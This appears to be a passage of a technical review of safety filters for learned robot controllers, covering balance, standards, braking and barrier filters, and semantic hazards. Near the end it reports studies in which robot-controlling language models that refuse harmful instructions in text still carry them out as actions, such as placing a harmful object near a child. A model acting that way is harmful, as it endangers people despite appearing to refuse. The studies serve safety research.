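Stopping with the power on is harder too. In the simplest model of balance, a walking robot can come to rest only if it places a foot v√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed, h the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration of gravity. At 1 m/s this is 30 cm. If someone is standing there or the floor is slippery, the robot cannot take that step. When the robot is standing still with its toes 12 cm ahead of its centre of mass, a push that moves it forward at more than 0.4 m/s forces it to step. The backup controller is therefore another balance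 controller, which must keep working during the emergency, and proving it safe requires an enclosure of the foot's contact with the ground. Crouching or sitting down before switching off would help, but this takes time and the robot must still be working. Putting a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base that stays upright without active balancing avoids most of the problem.

Existing standards leave a gap for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with mobility, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover these robots, which, in the words of ISO's summary, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under consultation, with more drafts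 and votes due before publication. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, which points to publication in about mid-2028. A second part will cover how companies install and use such robots, and neither part will apply in homes.

### Learned safety functions under European law

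The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. For six categories of machinery, an independent body must assess whether the product conforms. A European Parliament summary lists two that concern learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

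The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also networks whose training ended beforehand. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* interprets the wording as covering AI-based safety systems in general. The quadrotor's filter would fall under either reading because it updated its disturbance model in flight. The quadruped's safety network stayed fixed after training, so whether it is covered depends on the reading.

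Both categories depend on which component performs the safety function. A learned controller seems to fall outside them if it only proposes commands and a conventional filter can always stop the arm, because the filter then performs that function. Replacing the filter's formula with a trained network may therefore bring the machine under compulsory assessment, even if the controller does not change.

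## What overriding does to the learned policy, and what a dynamics bound leaves out

A diffusion policy is a learned controller that generates motions resembling its demonstrations. It starts from random numbers and turns them, step by step, into a chunk of future commands. Its training provides little guidance for situations far from the demonstrations, and people usually record the demonstrations without a safety filter running. If a filter later pushes the robot sideways, the next camera image may look unlike anything in the training data. The robot is still safe, but the policy's next commands may be useless, causing the task to fail.

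### Braking along the planned path

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a filter that changes only how fast the robot moves along its path. PACS adds up the joint movements in a chunk to get waypoints, then computes the fastest motion through all of them that the arm's limits allow. Up to 1,000 times a second, it checks a short piece of this motion followed by a stop on the same path. If the space the arm could occupy overlaps the space a person could reach, PACS carries out the last stop it approved, as ARMOUR does. When the person moves away, the arm continues from there. The check assumes limits on the arm's tracking error, the measurement errors, and the person's speed and acceleration.

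For tasks that involve contact, PACS instead limits the arm's kinetic energy. The limit is 0.265 J for a free hand, 0.014 J for a hand that the arm could trap, and 0.001 J for an eye. If the arm's effective mass is 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm/s.

Slowing the arm could itself disrupt a policy that receives the arm's speed as an input, so Römer and colleagues give their policy only camera images and joint angles. In their simulations, however, the policy received positions from the last two time steps, from which the speed can be calculated.

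The table shows how often the robot completed its task. The simulation used 100 runs per task, and the physical test used 30 runs.

| Test | Same motion, no safety stops | Barrier filter | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of three tasks | 70% | 4% | 69 to 72% |
| Physical arm, sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 43% | 80% |

On the physical arm, every run without a filter broke the safety limits, and no run with PACS did. The plotted paths support the proposed explanation, because the barrier filter often pushed the arm out of the region that the demonstrations covered. PACS also lowers task success in a way the table does not show. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs with its original controller, so converting its commands into a joint-space path lost about 20 percentage points before any braking. In the feeding task, also run on the physical arm, the counted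 trials used a printed face, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

PACS suits obstacles that move away. If someone leaves a box on the path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

### Getting around an obstacle

A barrier filter can also leave the gripper stuck at a box. Suppose the policy commands the gripper to move straight towards the box at 10 cm/s. At the edge of the safe set, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points at the box, so the gripper stops. If the command points 10° to one side, the gripper moves sideways at only 1.7 cm/s. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that the safe command closest to the policy's may therefore not take the robot around the obstacle or back to its task. Its filter keeps the barrier condition as a hard limit but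 favors commands that follow a route past the obstacle.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, changed the training data instead. They trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer. Each model received 50 ordinary demonstrations per task plus 150 more of one kind. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm, with a barrier filter running, completed the task without a collision.

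| Additional demonstrations | π0.5, sponge / drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge / drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% / 5% | 40% / 40% |
| Curved and offset paths, no blocking obstacle | 65% / 75% | 75% / 70% |
| Several ways around a blocking obstacle | 75% / 90% | 75% / 90% |

π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the varied demonstrations. Without the filter, it collided in 20 to 35% of sponge-task runs with familiar obstacles and in 50 to 65% with unfamiliar ones, depending on which varied data it was trained on.

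Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states that occur under the filter, provided the added demonstrations are closer to those states than the ordinary ones are. Engineers can hardly check this condition in advance, and the proof treats the states under the filter as fixed, although retraining the policy changes them. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem.

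### Training with the filter in place

With reinforcement learning, engineers can train the policy under the same filter that will run after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. The learner proposes a command, the filter may replace it, and the reward depends on what the robot actually did.

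They prove that, as training converges, the filtered policy earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The theorem requires a perfect filter, which replaces a command if and only if the command could take the robot out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The robot must also start in that set, the dynamics and the filter must stay the same, and the learning algorithm must converge.

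A perfect filter leaves the commands of every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. Because the filter makes every policy safe, no filtered policy can outperform the best safe one.

A filter built on an enclosure is normally stricter than a perfect filter. Suppose a robot can reach a shelf in 10 seconds through a narrow gap or in 15 seconds by a detour. If the assumed disturbances are twice as large as the real ones, the filter may block the gap, leaving the detour as the best route training can find. The theorem doesn't limit how much performance is lost this way.

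If the filter passes unsafe commands, the safety guarantee fails during and after training. The policy may also come to depend on the filter. An unsafe command from the policy earns the same reward as the command that replaces it, so training doesn't discourage it. Engineers therefore can't assume that the policy will behave well without the filter, or with a different one. The theorem also requires a fixed filter, so it doesn't cover one that keeps adjusting its bound, like the one on the quadruped.

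Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car, with five training runs per method on each of two tasks. One filter used a learned safety value and allowed some violations, though fewer than two standard learning methods had without a filter. The other simulated each proposed command followed by a stop, and allowed no violations. Both filtered policies performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones. However, the stop-based filter depends on an accurate simulation, which is much easier to obtain for a simulated car than for a real one.

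Engineers can apply a similar idea to imitation learning by recording demonstrations with the filter running. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, measured how fast people could move bottles with a remotely controlled arm. With a filter, people completed 132 transports an hour and never broke its limits, compared with 120 an hour and 5% of the time outside the limits without one. The study did not train a policy on the filtered demonstrations.

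### Errors in the measured state

A filter also depends on its sensors. If the cart's distance sensor can be wrong by 10 cm, the filter can require a reading of 1.3 m instead of 1.2 m. Alternatively, engineers can subtract 10 cm from the reading before it reaches the learned controller and leave the braking to that controller.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) compared these two options on simulated delivery drones. About 65 drones per episode flew along fixed routes that crossed and merged. Once a second, a policy trained with accurate positions set each drone to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. A near-collision was counted when two drones came within 100 m of each other.

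Zongo and Wei then degraded the satellite navigation by a factor R between 0 and 1. Positions could be wrong by up to 60R metres along each axis and speeds by up to 2R m/s, always in the direction that hid the danger. Both filters started from the same estimate of the most dangerous traffic consistent with the readings. The action filter used this estimate in a barrier condition to correct the policy's command. The observation filter gave the policy the estimate instead of the readings and did not change the policy's command.

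The action filter made no measurable difference. The table shows near-collisions per episode for the observation filter with an assumed R of 0.7, over 100 episodes at each level.

| Actual R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The correction did harm when navigation was accurate, and a filter that assumed too little error (R = 0.1) gave little protection once the actual R reached 0.25.

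Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier condition covers one second, but the policy has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds, and overriding single commands disrupts them. This is plausible, but the action filter was also a weak barrier filter. A valid one would have prevented every near-collision between drones that started at a safe distance, if the assumed error covered the actual error. This filter did not, perhaps partly because it assumed that the other drones would hold their speed when it predicted each drone's next second.

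The printed formula for the most dangerous traffic also fails at close range. With an assumed R of 0.7, it moves two drones towards each other by a total of 84 m along each axis, even if this takes them past each other. Two drones observed 50 m apart on one axis and 1 m apart on the other would end up 90 m apart in what is meant to be the worst case. Both filters have this error.

Zongo and Wei acknowledge that the observation filter has no guarantee of its own, because safety still depends on how the policy responds. They also assume accurate headings. The study shows that a well-trained policy can make better use of an error bound than a crude override can, but it doesn't show that observation filters are better in general.

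### A full cup over a laptop

A robot arm can carry a full cup over a laptop without touching anything or exceeding any speed limit, but a spill would still ruin the laptop. Brunke and colleagues call a rule against carrying the cup there a semantic constraint, because it depends on what the objects are.

Their program builds a labelled 3D map from camera images and asks the language model GPT-4o about the held object and each object nearby. When the arm holds a cup of water near a laptop, GPT-4o returns "above" as a forbidden position, "caution", and "constrained rotation". The program turns "above" into a barrier function by stretching the laptop's outline upwards to the top of the workspace. "Caution" makes the function α in the barrier condition less steep, so the arm approaches the forbidden region more slowly. The rotation rule is only a penalty in the optimisation, so the filter may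 still tilt the cup.

In tests where a person steered the arm near a laptop and books, the cup violated at least one constraint 59% of the time without a filter. A filter that enforced only collision constraints reduced this to 42%, and the semantic filter reduced it to zero. These figures cover only the constraints the program had generated, so they exclude any hazard that GPT-4o missed.

Brunke and colleagues tested the language model separately on more than 50 correct constraints. It found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. For safety, proposing incorrect constraints is better than missing correct ones, just as QSIM's spurious behaviours are better than missed ones. But QSIM's coverage is proven, while the 99% is a test result and probably optimistic, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it did well on the same data.

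The cup's position also doesn't fully capture the risk of a spill. A level cup 8 cm wide, with 1 cm of space below the rim, spills if it brakes steadily at more than about 2.5 m/s², so an emergency stop could cause the spill, as with the glass on the tray. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) points out that a shelf between the cup and the laptop lowers the risk, which a rule against every position above the laptop ignores.

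*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) learns the filter from camera data, for harms that are hard to express as a formula. In one example, a filter that simply switches to a backup prevented a spill but also stopped a diffusion policy from lifting a bag. Part of the problem is training on labels that mark only whether a state is a failure. The learned value then hardly changes until just before the spill, so the filter cannot tell a slightly better command from a slightly worse one in time to make a small correction.

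In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier filter called AEGIS to vision-language-action models. A vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the model has identified the right object and the ellipsoid contains all of it. But AEGIS discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre as outliers, which on a jug could include the handle. The theorem does not cover the rest of the arm or a second obstacle.

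Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10% in simulation. Huang and colleagues built their filter with the same method, and with ordinary demonstrations it reduced π0.5's success on the sponge task from 30% to 5%. Whether such a filter helps or hinders the task seems to depend on how well the policy recovers after the filter overrides it.

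### The same motion with a different goal

If a robot carries a cup over a laptop while doing a harmless task, taking a different path removes the danger. But changing the path can't make an unsafe goal safe, such as pouring water on a running laptop, which is one of the test instructions in *RoboSafe* (2025).

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems using pairs of tasks that need the same kind of motion, only one of which is acceptable. For example, the robot inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. A filter that receives only positions, speeds and obstacle outlines has no basis for treating them differently. Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on the safe tasks alone. As the models improved at these, they also completed more of the unsafe ones, and the same happened on a physical arm.

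Chen and colleagues first tried a separate vision-language model that could halt the robot, but it also missed some unsafe cases. They also tried adding demonstrations of refusal to the training data, but the policies then tended to react to superficial cues and failed when the safe and unsafe versions of a task looked or sounded alike. Screening the instruction alone is not enough either, because an ordinary instruction can be dangerous in a particular scene. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) presents a set of such tasks.

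General-purpose language models that control robots have a related weakness. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares their answers in text with their behaviour on five unsafe tasks, in simulation and on a real robot, and concludes that their refusals in text do not carry over to robot control. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), the control program limits commands that are too fast or out of bounds, but those limits do not address the goal of the instructions, which is to put a harmful object where it could hurt a child or a pet. The paper proposes asking the same model, before the robot moves, whether it would carry out the instruction, and stopping if it answers no.

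These checks are also slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, puts the rate of checks that rely on language-model reasoning at about one per second, and an arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers half a metre in that time. If the check rejects a goal when the arm is already moving and carrying a knife, the arm still needs a valid bound on its stopping distance to stop without hitting anyone.
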